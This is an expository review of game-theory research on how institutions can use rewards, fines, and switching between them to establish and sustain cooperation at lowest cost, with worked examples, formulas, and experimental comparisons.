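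An institution that has to change policy gradually may not need a larger budget. Chen and colleagues compare their rule with a gradual one in which the share of money going to rewards equals the share of cooperators, and the gradual rule does worse on a grid. But that rule moves money in the wrong direction, towards rewards as cooperation spreads. If the share going to rewards instead equals the share of defectors, the formulas above give the same minimum budget as an abrupt switch, 0.31. The gradual shift gives a weaker incentive when cooperators make up more or less than half the population, so it takes longer.

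### What it costs to establish and restore cooperation

A budget is a ceiling on spending, and the institution spends nothing on a group that has nobody to reward or fine. At 1% cooperation, only 5% of groups of five contain a cooperator, so a reward scheme costs little at first, while a fine scheme spends its full budget on nearly every group. At 99% cooperation, the fine scheme costs less because few groups contain a defector.

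Under the replicator equation, lifting cooperation from 1% to 99% in the example costs approximately the following amounts per member of the population:

| Budget per member | Rewards alone | Fines alone | Switching at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Never gets there | Never gets there | Gets there |
| 0.7 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 1.7 |

Rewards and fines cost the same over this range because each is slow and expensive in one half of it. Switching between them avoids using either in its expensive half. The advantage is greatest at a budget of 0.7 because this barely exceeds the 0.6 that either tool needs by itself, so a single tool makes very slow progress in its difficult half.

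Chen and colleagues also find that switching has the lowest establishment cost. They calculate that fines alone cost as much as rewards alone or slightly more.

The difference is largest when a single defector appears in a cooperative population. Restoring full cooperation then costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with fines, and the ratio grows in proportion to population size. In a population of 10,000, divided into 2,000 groups of five, one defector triggers a fine in one group, while a reward scheme pays all 2,000. The switching policy uses fines at this stage, so recovery costs about as little as with fines alone.

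These figures exclude the cost of monitoring, which would make the ratio much smaller.

### Switching neighbourhood by neighbourhood

Chen and colleagues repeat the analysis on a square grid of 10,000 players. Each player takes part in five overlapping groups and copies only neighbours. The institution applies its rule separately in each group, so it can reward cooperators in one group while fining defectors in another.

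With a budget of 0.22 per member, rewards alone produce scattered clusters of cooperators with defectors among them. The switching policy starts the same way, but wherever a cluster becomes dense enough, the local institution switches from rewards to fines. The cluster then becomes solid and expands until no defectors remain. Chen and colleagues therefore call punishment a "booster stage". In their example where fines alone succeed, the budget is 0.75.

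The 0.22 is also below the 0.31 required in a well-mixed population. An institution that knows only the average level of cooperation across the grid finds it harder to establish full cooperation than one that knows the level in each neighbourhood. Local information therefore has a monetary value, although the model includes no cost for obtaining it. The best switching point on the grid is still about 50%.

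The main results also hold when players or the institution make errors, and when everyone pays an equal tax to fund the budget, since the tax lowers every payoff by the same amount.

### An entry fee and the freedom to stay out

The switching policy uses rewards to get past the point at which fines begin to work. In 2012, Sasaki and colleagues proposed getting past it by letting people stay out of the game instead. Sasaki later worked out every possible outcome of the model.

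People who join pay an entry fee to the institution, and those who stay out earn nothing. The example uses groups of up to five, with c = 1, r = 3 and a fee of 0.5. Contributions benefit only the other participants, so a player gains 1 by defecting. If participation is compulsory, a fine budget of 0.2 per member protects full cooperation, but converting a population of defectors takes a budget of 1.

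When people can stay out, any fine budget above 0.2 eventually leads to full cooperation from any starting point. Cooperation starts as it does in the model of Sigmund and colleagues. People leave a population of defectors, and cooperators who then meet earn 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 each and attract others. Defectors may restart the cycle, but small random disturbances eventually bring the population close enough to full cooperation for the fines to keep it there.

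The entry fee of 0.5 would more than cover a budget of 0.2, so such an institution could pay for itself. But the result describes only the final outcome, which could take a long time to reach if the budget is barely above 0.2.

The option to stay out helps rewards much less than punishments. Full cooperation still requires a budget of 1, and the option is harmful at budgets between 0.2 and about 0.28. When participation is compulsory, rewards of this size sustain a mixture in which less than one sixth of people cooperate. A defector in that mixture gets less than 0.5 from other people's contributions, which does not cover the fee. Everyone therefore leaves when they have the option, and cooperation disappears.

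*Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) again considers rewards as the first step, this time for public goods that people cannot opt out of and that partly fail if too few contribute. A single donor can start the process, as with the reward fund that leads to pool punishment. Contributors who do not donate later displace the donors, but cooperation can outlast the fund if the risk of failure is large enough to give people their own reason to contribute.

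### Comparing rewards and fines in experiments

In the models, a reward and a fine of equal size have the same effect on behaviour. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combines 187 effect sizes from 76 papers to see how well each works on people. It measures each effect as d, the difference between average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

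| Type of study | Rewards (d) | Punishments (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Played once | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Played repeatedly | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Incentive is costly to give | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Incentive is free to give | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Incentive comes from a central source | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Incentive comes from other participants | 0.52 | 0.78 |

Rewards and punishments did not differ significantly in their overall effect on cooperation (p = 0.09), and their effects were almost equal when given centrally, as an overseer would give them. Punishments by other participants appeared to work better than central ones, but that difference disappeared once Balliet and colleagues controlled for the cost of giving the incentive. They suggest that people respond better to costly incentives because paying for them signals concern for the group. An overseer whose budget comes from elsewhere may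 not benefit from this.

Punishments that took one unit from the target for each unit spent were about as effective as those that took four (d of 0.87 and 0.90), although in the models this ratio should matter a great deal. However, only a few studies used either ratio, and they differed in other ways too.

The averages also combine very different results from different countries. Punishment had a d of 1.27 in Australian studies and −0.03 in Russian ones, so an institution that based its fines on an Australian experiment could spend its whole budget in Russia without increasing cooperation.

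Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, compared rewards and fines of the same size. In their experiment, 144 students in Brescia played in groups of six that changed every round. Helping cost 10 units and gave the other members 20 units in total. After ten rounds without incentives, the students played ten more under one of six conditions: a reward of 5 units for cooperators, a fine of 5 units for defectors, or no incentive, each with or without a free option to sit out.

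The last column of the table takes out the rewards and fines themselves. It gives the approximate gain per person over ten rounds from cooperation alone:

| Condition | Cooperation among those who played | Sat out | Final balance, starting from 100 | Gain from cooperation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 15% | – | 115 | 15 |
| Reward | 32% | – | 148 | 32 |
| Fine | 55% | – | 133 | 55 |
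| Option to sit out | 21% | 1% | 121 | 21 |
| Reward and option to sit out | 49% | 2% | 172 | 48 |
| Fine and option to sit out | 45% | 15% | 115 | 38 |

When players could not sit out, the fine raised cooperation far more than the reward, although both changed the payoff difference by 5. This contradicts the assumption that only payoff differences matter. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that a fine draws attention to misbehaviour and makes the choice feel like a moral one.

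They also conclude that rewards combined with the option to sit out worked best economically, because players ended with the highest balances. But about two fifths of that condition's 57-unit lead over the control was the institution's own money. Fines without the option to sit out produced the largest gain from cooperation alone.

The option to sit out made rewards more effective and, if anything, made fines less effective, which is the opposite of what Sasaki and colleagues predict. But the experiment does not test their model closely. Its fine of 5 was always smaller than a defector's advantage of 10, however few defectors there were, whereas under a fixed budget of 5 per member, a lone defector in a group of six would have lost 30. Each condition also had only 24 participants in a single session, so a few influential players could have affected the comparison.

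In experiments, groups often earn more with rewards than with punishment. *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment by David Rand and others in which players could reward or punish one another over many rounds. Both options increased cooperation, but groups with rewards earned much more. In many experiments, a reward gives the recipient three units for every unit spent, so players can profit just by exchanging rewards. Earnings in these experiments are therefore a poor measure of how well rewards support the public good.

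None of these comparisons reproduces the dilution that drives the fixed-budget models. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, offer some evidence on the effect of concentrating fines. In their experiments with the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the better response to a defector, severe punishment outperformed mild punishment of the same cost only when cooperation was very unlikely without sanctions. Under a fixed fine budget, punishment is instead most severe when nearly everyone cooperates, so the institution may spend more per defector than it needs to at that stage.

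### Using both

Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2003), in *The Carrot or the Stick*, studied rewards and punishments together in a two-player game. A proposer offered a split of $2.40. Depending on the condition, the responder could then pay to increase the proposer's earnings, pay to reduce them, do both or do neither. Nobody met the same partner twice, which ruled out attempts to build a relationship.

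Rewards alone had little influence on offers and punishments alone had some, but the combination had a dramatic effect. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues' rule that an institution should never use both at once, because that rule applies to an institution that has to divide a fixed sum. In the experiment, having one option did not reduce the money available for the other.

People who can use both rewards and punishments tend to switch from the first to the second, as the policy does, but for a different reason. Chen and colleagues note that in several experiments players first rewarded cooperators and later punished defectors, usually as contributions were falling. Team leaders also turned to punishment after seeing much complete free riding. Under a fixed budget, fines are weakest at such times. These players did not face the model's budget rule, so their behaviour was not necessarily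 a mistake, and in those experiments punishment prevented complete free riding better than rewards.

### Do incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation?

Some people cooperate without any incentive, and paying or fining them could weaken their reasons for doing so. Psychologists call this crowding out. According to Balliet and colleagues, an incentive may make people feel controlled, see an ethical decision as a business decision, or think that others cooperate only for the money.

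Crowding out would raise the budget an institution needs. Suppose people in the example value cooperating for its own sake at 0.4. The effective gap is then 0.2, and the switching policy needs a budget of about 0.10 per member. If the incentive destroys that motive, the gap returns to 0.6 and the budget has to triple.

Several experiments found that sanctions reduce cooperation. In the data of Balliet and colleagues, two experiments by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick have effects of −0.43 and −0.67. Bravo and Squazzoni explain that weak sanctions in that research led people to see the situation as a competition between self-interested players. Some experiments by Jan-Willem van Prooijen and others found effects as low as −0.91. Most of these negative results come from studies that did not pay participants according to their decisions. Punishment had an average effect of 0.31 across all such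 studies, compared with 0.74 when real money was at stake.

The average effects are positive, so any crowding out was usually smaller than the direct effect of the incentive. Bravo and Squazzoni interpret their results as evidence against crowding out, because even a fine too small to make cooperation profitable raised it from 15% to 55%. But their participants had just played ten rounds in which cooperation declined, so they had little voluntary cooperation left to crowd out compared with a community where most people already cooperate.

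Crowding out may also be delayed until the incentive ends. Most of the evidence on this comes from other kinds of behaviour. For example, *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) counts nine earlier meta-analyses of whether incentives erode motivation, and its own analysis concerns performance at tasks. This matters for "first carrot, then stick", which withdraws rewards when half the population cooperates. In the model, people respond only to current payoffs, so a fine can replace a reward without any loss. Real cooperators might resent losing a payment they had come to expect, and some might defect. Cooperation could then fall below the level at which fines work, and a budget of 0.31 would leave no margin for such a fall.

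## The expected cost of incentives in a finite population

In a finite population, an institution has to keep paying for incentives because mutation keeps producing new defectors, who sometimes take over by chance. In an infinite population without mutation, it could stop fining people once the last defector was gone. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, calculate the cost when the institution spends a fixed amount per person. They look for the incentive θ that keeps long-run cooperation at or above a target ω at the lowest cost.

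### The smallest sufficient incentive

Setting the long-run share of cooperation, 1/(1 + exp(β(N − 1)(g − θ))), equal to ω and solving for θ gives the smallest incentive that reaches the target:

θ₀ = g + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β)

The first term closes the gap between defectors and cooperators. The second is a margin against chance. In the donation game with 100 players, b = 2 and c = 1, the gap g is 1.02. For a target of 99% and β = 0.1, the margin is ln(99)/9.9, or 0.46, so θ₀ is about 1.48. Other targets and selection intensities give these values:

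| Target | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None needed | 0.91 | 1.009 | 1.019 |
| 50% | 1.020 | 1.020 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| 90% | 3.24 | 1.24 | 1.042 | 1.022 |
| 99% | 5.66 | 1.48 | 1.067 | 1.025 |
| 99.9% | 8.00 | 1.72 | 1.090 | 1.027 |

For targets above 50%, θ₀ falls as β rises, because people who are more sensitive to payoffs need a smaller margin. Duong and Han write that θ₀ rises, which contradicts their formula. At β = 0.01, noise alone is enough to meet a target of 25%.

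The margin also shrinks as the population grows. With 1,000 players, β = 0.1 and a target of 99%, θ₀ is only 1.05.

### From one mutant to a uniform population

The total cost depends on how long the population stays mixed and how many cooperators it has during that time. Duong and Han follow the population from the appearance of a single mutant until everyone plays the same strategy again, a period we call an episode here.

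The state of the population is described by the number of cooperators, i, among N players. At each update, one player may copy another under the Fermi rule, and the number of cooperators rises or falls by one with total probability i(N − i)/N². With 50 cooperators among 100 players, one update in four changes the number on average. With a single cooperator, only about one in a hundred does, because most comparisons are between two defectors.

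When the number of cooperators changes, it rises with probability 1/(1 + γ), where γ = exp(β(g − θ)) is the ratio of losses to gains. With θ = 1.48 and β = 0.1, γ is 0.955, so 51.2% of changes add a cooperator. Over many changes, this small bias produces the 99% cooperation.

The next step is to count how many updates the population spends at each number of cooperators. Put the probabilities of moving between mixed states into a matrix U. The powers of U give the probability of being in each state after one update, two updates, and so on. Adding them all up gives the expected number of updates in each state before the episode ends:

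I + U + U² + U³ + … = (I − U)⁻¹

Mathematicians call this the fundamental matrix. Its entry n(i, j) is the expected number of updates with j cooperators if the episode starts with i.

Inverting a matrix of this size usually gives no usable formula. Here it does, because the gap g is the same whatever the number of cooperators, which is not true of games such as climate agreements with a threshold. Duong and Han need only two rows of the matrix, one for episodes that start with a single cooperator and one for those that start with a single defector. In terms of γ, they are:

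n(1, j) = N²/(j(N − j)) × (1 + γ)(1 − γ^(N−j)) / (1 − γ^N)

n(N − 1, j) = N²/(j(N − j)) × (1 + γ)γ^(N−j−1)(1 − γ^j) / (1 − γ^N)

In the example, an episode that starts with a lone cooperator lasts 1,370 updates on average. The population spends about 197 of them with exactly one cooperator and 7 with exactly fifty. An episode that starts with a lone defector lasts about 685.

### The total bill

With j cooperators, the institution pays jθ in rewards or (N − j)θ in fines at each update, if leverage is 1. Duong and Han assume that an episode is equally likely to start with a lone cooperator or a lone defector, so they average the two rows:

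E(reward) = (θ/2) × Σ [n(1, j) + n(N − 1, j)] × j

E(fine) = (θ/2) × Σ [n(1, j) + n(N − 1, j)] × (N − j)

The sums run over all mixed states, from j = 1 to N − 1. For 100 players and θ = 1.48, they come to about 77,200 for rewards and 75,300 for fines.

Duong and Han also prove limits that anyone can check by hand. If H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1), which is 5.18 for 100 players, then either bill lies between

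N²θ/2 × (H + 1/(N − 1)) and N(N − 1)θ × (H + 1)

In the example, these limits are about 38,500 and 90,800.

The numbers look very large for a game in which cooperating costs 1, partly because the institution pays everyone eligible at every update, even though only one player considers copying another in each update. If it paid once per 100 updates instead, each player would have one chance, on average, to copy someone between payments, and the reward bill would be about 772, or 7.7 per member. This change divides every bill by the same number, so it doesn't affect which incentive is cheapest, but it matters if E is read as an amount of money.

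The same accounting explains why E grows roughly as N² ln N when θ is fixed. The cost per member per round of N updates grows only as ln N.

For a given target and population size, the cost at θ₀ is proportional to θ₀, because the target fixes γ. The institution therefore pays more when people respond less to payoffs. To reach 99% cooperation among 100 players, it pays about 294,600 in rewards per episode if β = 0.01, but 55,500 if β = 1.

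### Why fines cost less above the gap

Duong and Han prove that rewards cost less than fines if θ is below g, the same if θ equals g, and more if θ is above g. When θ equals g, the number of cooperators is as likely to rise as to fall, and episodes start equally often from either end, so the population has as many cooperators as defectors on average. A larger incentive raises the average number of cooperators, so there are more people to reward and fewer to fine.

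An incentive has to exceed g to secure cooperation more than half the time. So if the institution pays θ₀, rewards are cheaper for cooperation targets below 50% and fines for targets above it.

The difference is small, though. In the example, rewards cost less than 3% more than fines, and even under extremely strong selection they cost only about 19% more in a population of 100. Yet in the fixed-budget model of Chen and colleagues, restoring cooperation after a single defection costs at least 1,000 times as much with rewards. The difference here is small largely because of the assumption about where episodes start. Averaged over an episode, only 50.6% of the players in the example cooperate, although the incentive is large enough for 99% cooperation in the long run.

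### When a larger incentive lowers the bill

Raising θ makes each payment larger, but the population becomes uniform sooner, so the institution makes fewer payments. Which effect is stronger depends on the selection intensity.

If β is small, a larger incentive barely changes how people copy, so the expected cost rises with θ and the smallest sufficient incentive costs the least. If β is large, an incentive close to g leaves the population drifting back and forth for a long time, while a slightly larger one makes almost every change go in the same direction. The expected cost then rises with θ at first, falls over some range just above g, and rises again. Duong and Han call the change from one pattern to the other a phase transition.

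The threshold is β* = F*/g, where F* depends only on the population size and the type of incentive. For rewards, F* is 10.93 with three players, 6.65 with four and 3.15 with fifty. In a donation game with 50 players, b = 1.8 and c = 1, the threshold is therefore about 3.0. In a public goods game with 50 players in groups of five, r = 3 and c = 1, g is 0.45 and the threshold is 7.0. At β = 10, the reward with the lowest expected cost in that game is 0.59, nearly a third larger than the smallest reward sufficient for a target of 70%.

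With three players, the reward bill has a short formula:

E(reward) = (9θ/4) × (5 + (4eˣ − 1)/(1 + eˣ + e²ˣ)), where x = β(θ − g)

Duong and Han use it for a donation game with b = 1.8, c = 1 and β = 10, in which g is 1.9:

| Target | Smallest sufficient reward | Bill at that reward | Cheapest reward | Bill at the cheapest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.85 | 23.60 | 1.85 | 23.60 |
| 70% | 1.94 | 26.45 | 2.16 | 25.61 |
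| 99.9999% | 2.59 | 29.17 | 2.59 | 29.17 |

For a target of 70%, raising the reward by 11% reduces the institution's cost by 3% and raises long-run cooperation to 99.5%.

The saving can be larger in bigger populations. With 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, β = 10 and a cooperation target of 99%, the smallest reward that meets the target is 1.025, and the expected cost is about 53,300. Raising the reward to 1.25 cuts the expected cost by 21%, to about 42,100, and the population then cooperates almost all the time.

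The larger reward is also safer. When selection is strong, θ₀ is only slightly above the gap, so an institution that slightly underestimates the gap can end up with almost no cooperation. If the gap g were 1.03 instead of 1.02, a reward of 1.025 would yield less than 1% cooperation, while a reward of 1.25 would still work as planned.

To find the cheapest incentive, Duong and Han give this procedure:

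1. Calculate g from the game and the population size.
2. Calculate θ₀ from g, β, N and the target.
3. Find F* for the population size, then divide it by g to get the threshold β*.
4. If β is no higher than β*, use θ₀.
5. If β is higher, find θ₂, the incentive at which the bill stops falling and starts to rise again.
6. Use θ₀ if it is at least as large as θ₂. Otherwise, compare the bills at θ₀ and θ₂ and use the cheaper one.

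Their proof that the expected cost has only one such dip holds up to some population size. They checked numerically that this range includes populations of 100, and they conjecture that the result holds for all sizes. The procedure also needs a value for β, which an institution would have to estimate from experiments on its own population.

### Choosing the cheaper tool at each step

An institution that pays a fixed price per head can switch between rewards and fines without affecting the spread of cooperation. Duong, Durbac and Han (2023), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, study an institution that uses whichever is cheaper at the moment. If a is the leverage of rewards and b here is the leverage of fines, it pays

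θ × min(j/a, (N − j)/b)

when there are j cooperators. With equal leverage, it rewards cooperators while they are a minority and fines defectors once they are. This is the same switch at 50% that Chen and colleagues recommend, but for a different reason. Under their fixed budget, switching makes the incentive stronger, whereas here the incentive stays the same and switching makes it cheaper. If fines have a leverage of 1.5 and rewards a leverage of 1, the institution should switch at 40% cooperators. Once either tool is at least N − 1 times as effective as the other, it should use only that one.

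In the example with 100 players and θ = 1.48, the mixed scheme costs about 20,100 per episode, roughly a quarter of the cost of using reward or punishment alone. The relative saving grows with the population. For much of each episode, nearly everyone cooperates or nearly everyone defects. Either incentive alone must be applied to nearly everyone at one of these extremes, whereas the mixed scheme applies to only a few people at both. The factor H in the cost, which grows with ln N, is therefore replaced by one that never exceeds about 1.39 at equal leverage.

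Duong and colleagues prove that, for equal leverage, the mixed scheme also has a phase transition. With three players, b = 2 and c = 1, it occurs at β = 3.67, compared with about 5.5 for rewards alone. An institution that switches between rewards and punishments can therefore benefit from a larger incentive at weaker selection than one that only rewards.

The mixed scheme relies most on knowing how many people cooperate, since the institution has to choose between reward and punishment before it spends any money. In the model, a wrong choice wastes money but does not harm cooperation.

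### Where episodes start

If cooperators are present 99% of the time, nearly all new mutants are defectors who appear among cooperators. The assumption that half of all episodes start with a lone cooperator is then far from true. Duong and colleagues acknowledge this and give the correct weights for the long run, which are the long-run shares of defection and cooperation.

The choice of weights changes the bills considerably. These are the approximate costs per episode for 100 players, β = 0.1 and θ = 1.48:

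| How the episode starts | Rewards | Fines | Mixed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one cooperator | 61,100 | 142,200 | 32,600 |
| With one defector | 93,300 | 8,400 | 7,700 |
| Equal chance of either | 77,200 | 75,300 | 20,100 |
| 1% cooperator, 99% defector | 93,000 | 9,700 | 7,900 |

Fines look hardly better than rewards with equal chances, and the mixed scheme looks far better than both. With the long-run weights, however, rewards cost almost ten times as much as fines, and the mixed scheme is less than a fifth cheaper than fines alone. An institution whose population already cooperates gains little from being able to pay rewards.

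Duong and colleagues defend equal chances as a description of the intermediate run, which is long enough for one strategy to take over but too short for the next mutant to appear. They also point out that many simulations start from a uniform population or an even mixture of strategies and stop when the population becomes uniform. Equal chances are a reasonable assumption for an institution that doesn't know what kind of population it will face. The last row of the table is a better guide for an institution that wants to maintain cooperation for years.

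Starting conditions matter less for the phase transition. Duong, Durbac and Han (2024) repeat the calculation for populations that start with all defectors in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*. With three or four players, the expected cost still falls over some range of θ when selection is strong, provided that the institution doesn't stop paying early.

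### Payments in a uniform population

E leaves out rewards paid while everyone cooperates, although under a successful reward scheme the population spends most of its time in that state. In the example, the scheme pays 148 units at every update while all 100 players cooperate. E also leaves out fines imposed while everyone defects, but that state is rare at a target of 99%.

The cost per mutant can also include payments made while waiting for the mutant to appear, in addition to those made during the episode that follows. If a mutant appears once every 10,000 updates on average, rewards then cost about 1.56 million per mutant and fines about 24,600, using the long-run weights. The mixed scheme still costs 7,900 because it pays nobody when the population is uniform. As mutants become rarer, the ratio of reward costs to fine costs approaches 99, the ratio of cooperators to defectors.

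The finding that rewards cost only slightly more than fines therefore applies to episodes and should not guide the choice between permanent schemes. Later work on optimising social welfare has the same problem, because both *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) and Nguyen and colleagues use the same cost sums with equal starting chances.

### One episode is not a campaign

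E understates the cost of establishing cooperation, because most episodes end with everyone defecting again. At θ = 1.48, a lone cooperator among 99 defectors takes over only 4.6% of the time. The institution should therefore expect to go through about 22 episodes to get one success, at a total cost of 1.33 million in rewards or 3.1 million in fines. The second figure excludes the fines imposed on all 100 defectors between episodes, so rewards are clearly the cheaper way to start.

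The incentive with the lowest cost per episode can also be a poor choice for establishing cooperation. A reward of 4 would raise the cost of an episode that starts with a lone cooperator from 61,100 to 266,000. But cooperation would then spread to the whole population in 26% of such episodes, and the expected cost of establishing it would fall to about 1.03 million.

To turn any of these figures into an annual budget, an institution would need to know how often people compare payoffs and how often they experiment with another strategy, neither of which is given in the model.

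### More frequent mutation

The formulas hold only if each episode ends before the next mutant appears. In the example, an average episode lasts about 1,030 updates, so the mutation rate has to be well below 0.1% per update. At a rate of 1%, about ten more mutants would appear during an average episode.

Duong, Durbac and Han's 2024 paper adds mutation to the probabilities of gaining and losing a cooperator, so that a defector can become a cooperator without copying one. In their simulations with six players, more frequent mutation lowers the cost of rewards if selection is weak. If selection is strong and the institution pays in every mixed state, the effect of mutation on cost is much more complicated. They still count costs only until the population becomes uniform, so these totals do not cover long-term maintenance either.

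*Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) examines the long run in an infinite population with a fixed budget per member. Mutation always keeps some defectors in the population, so cooperation is never complete. With a large enough budget, cooperation settles above 50%, at a level that is highest if the institution spends everything on fines, lowest if it spends everything on rewards, and in between if it divides the money. This fits how a fixed budget works when most members cooperate, since rewards are spread over many cooperators while fines are concentrated on a few defectors.

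## Paying only when and where it changes behaviour

An institution that rewards every cooperator all the time spends much of its money on people who would have cooperated anyway. It can save some of that money by stopping rewards once cooperation is common, or by paying only those cooperators who are likely to switch to defecting. Both approaches need more information than a blanket reward, and both can backfire.

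### Stopping when cooperators are common

In *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation*, Han and Tran-Thanh (2018) study an institution that pays each cooperator θ when there are at most t cooperators and pays nobody when there are more. Duong and Han analyse the special case t = N − 1, in which the institution pays cooperators in every mixed state.

The target for long-run cooperation fixes the product of t and θ. With the payment, the chance of gaining a cooperator divided by the chance of losing one is exp(β(θ − g)). Without it, this ratio is exp(−βg). Multiplying the ratios for all N − 1 mixed states gives the long-run odds of cooperation, exp(β(tθ − (N − 1)g)). To reach a share ω, the institution therefore needs

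tθ ≥ (N − 1)g + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/β

Han and Tran-Thanh use the donation game with 100 players, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.1. For a target of 99%, the two terms on the right are 101 and 46, so tθ must be at least 147. A payment of 5 is enough if the institution pays until there are 30 cooperators, and a payment of 40 is enough if it stops at 4.

These combinations all reach the target, but their costs per episode differ enormously:

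| Pays up to this many cooperators (t) | Payment per cooperator (θ) | Expected cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 1.7 billion |
| 4 | 40 | 380 million |
| 30 | 5 | 8.6 million |
| 80 | 1.84 | 113,000 |
| 95 | 1.55 | 64,000 |
| 99 | 1.48 | 77,000 |

Stopping early is expensive because the number of cooperators keeps returning to the threshold. With t = 30 and θ = 5, about 60% of changes add a cooperator while the institution pays, but only 47% do once it stops. The number of cooperators climbs to 30, drifts a little higher, then falls back and triggers the payments again. Each time it reaches 31, it has only about one chance in 12,000 of reaching 100 before it returns to 30. Falling to zero is even less likely, so the institution keeps paying for a very long time.

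For a payment of 5, raising the threshold from 30 to 70 cuts the expected cost from 8.6 million to 372,000. The cost is lowest, at about 173,000, if the institution stops paying at 91 cooperators. From there, the population has about a 1 in 14 chance of reaching full cooperation without further payments. Continuing to pay until there are 99 cooperators raises the cost to 239,000, because the extra payments go to almost everyone. This matches Han and Tran-Thanh's finding that cooperators can maintain their numbers without payments once they make up about 90% of the population.

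Their comparison holds the payment per cooperator constant, which makes stopping early look better than it is. An institution that pays in every mixed state can meet the same target with a payment of 1.48 instead of 5. If the institution can choose both the payment and the threshold, a threshold of 95 saves about 17% compared with 99. The saving is about a third if nearly all episodes start with a single defector, as they do when cooperation is already established.

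A threshold can save much more in a permanent reward scheme, because rewards then stop while everyone cooperates. With one mutant every 10,000 updates, a threshold of 95 cuts the cost per mutant from 1.56 million to about 63,000. Fines are still cheaper, at 24,600. The institution also doesn't have to react to the first four defectors.

### When stopping early fails

Strong selection removes the advantage of stopping early. At β = 1, Han and Tran-Thanh find that the institution should always pay up to N − 1 cooperators. Without payments, 73.5% of changes remove a cooperator, so defection is likely to spread even from a single defector. With a payment of 1.5, an episode costs about 70,000 if the institution pays up to 99 cooperators, 86,000 if it stops at 98, and 44 million if it stops at 90.

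At the other extreme, Duong and colleagues (2024) analyse an institution that pays only when there is exactly one cooperator. They prove that its expected cost always rises with θ, whether episodes can start from either uniform population or only from all defectors. The cheapest payment is therefore the smallest that reaches the target. Under infinitely strong selection, any payment above g makes the cost infinite, because the payment attracts a second cooperator, the institution stops paying, one of the two defects, and the cycle repeats forever.

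More frequent mutation lowers the cost of this scheme in the six-player simulations, probably because spontaneous switches help the population escape the cycle. But the formula for tθ holds only when mutation is rare. With t = 30 and θ = 5, the institution pays at most 150 per update, so an episode that costs 8.6 million must last more than 50,000 updates. If mutants appear every 10,000 updates, the population will spend most of its time near 30% cooperation rather than the 99% the formula predicts.

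In a very large population, chance does not move cooperation away from the threshold. If θ exceeds g, cooperation settles there, with payments switching on and off. The institution then pays each cooperator g on average, however large the individual payments are.

The mutation rate can also change which scheme is best. *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?* (2021) studies payments for fair behaviour in a money-dividing game played on a grid. At mutation rates like those in behavioural experiments, the best schemes can differ significantly from those for rare mutation.

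### Paying at the edge of a cluster

On a network, a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate has no defector to copy, so paying that person may achieve nothing.

*Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (Han, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) tests this on a grid of 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. Each player plays with four neighbours and then copies the one with the highest score. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.8 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. There is no mutation.

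Under a global rule, the institution pays every cooperator while the total number of cooperators is below a threshold. Under a local rule, it pays a cooperator only if no more than a set number of that player's neighbours cooperate.

The global rule produces high cooperation only if its threshold is above about 85% of the population. With a lower threshold, payments push cooperation above it, the institution stops paying, cooperation falls, and the payments resume. The local rule brings full cooperation if the institution pays every cooperator with at least one defecting neighbour. If it pays only those with two or more, cooperation settles at a lower level and the institution has to keep paying to maintain it.

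The payment θ also has to be large enough to change behaviour. A lone defector among cooperators scores 4 × 1.8 = 7.2, while each cooperator next to it scores 3 from its other neighbours. If the institution pays all cooperators, the defector switches when 3 + θ exceeds 7.2, so θ must exceed 4.2.

The local rule requires a payment of at least 5.2, because some cooperators border two such defectors and score only 2 + θ. Under the global rule, these cooperators can copy a paid neighbour inside the cluster who scores 4 + θ, but under the local rule that neighbour is unpaid and scores only 4. Payments inside a cluster therefore have some use, because they give cooperators at the edge a successful example to copy. The global rule is cheaper for payments between 4.2 and 5.2. Above 5.2, the local rule is cheaper, because the number of cooperators on the edge falls as cooperation spreads.

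The local rule saves a lot when imitation involves chance. With the Fermi rule and a payment of 3, it costs about 220,000 in a typical run, compared with 2.1 million for paying every cooperator. A smaller payment is enough because random copying breaks up the cycles.

Han and colleagues also let the institution see every player's score. It can then pay a cooperator just enough to outscore a more successful defecting neighbour, or add enough to win the defector over. Both versions cost only slightly less than the simple local rule, so on this grid an institution that knows who cooperates gains little from knowing the scores too.

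### Networks with hubs

In many social networks, a few people have many links and most have only a few. *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (Cimpeanu, Han and Santos, 2019) repeats the grid experiment on such networks, with 5,000 players and an average of four links each. A player's score is the sum over all links, so well-connected players can earn far more than others.

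They use two types of network. In one, newcomers mostly link to players who already have many links. In the other, each newcomer links to two players who are already linked to each other. This creates many triangles of linked players, which researchers call high clustering.

In the clustered network, defectors who start out in the hubs can quickly take over if there are no payments. Even a very small payment to all cooperators, made at any point while cooperation is declining, leads to full cooperation. Paying more, or continuing to pay once more than half the population cooperates, adds cost with almost no benefit.

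The network with few triangles already has high cooperation without payments, and medium-sized payments can reduce that cooperation. In one example, paying every cooperator 5 whenever cooperation is at or below 80% makes cooperation rise and fall in cycles.

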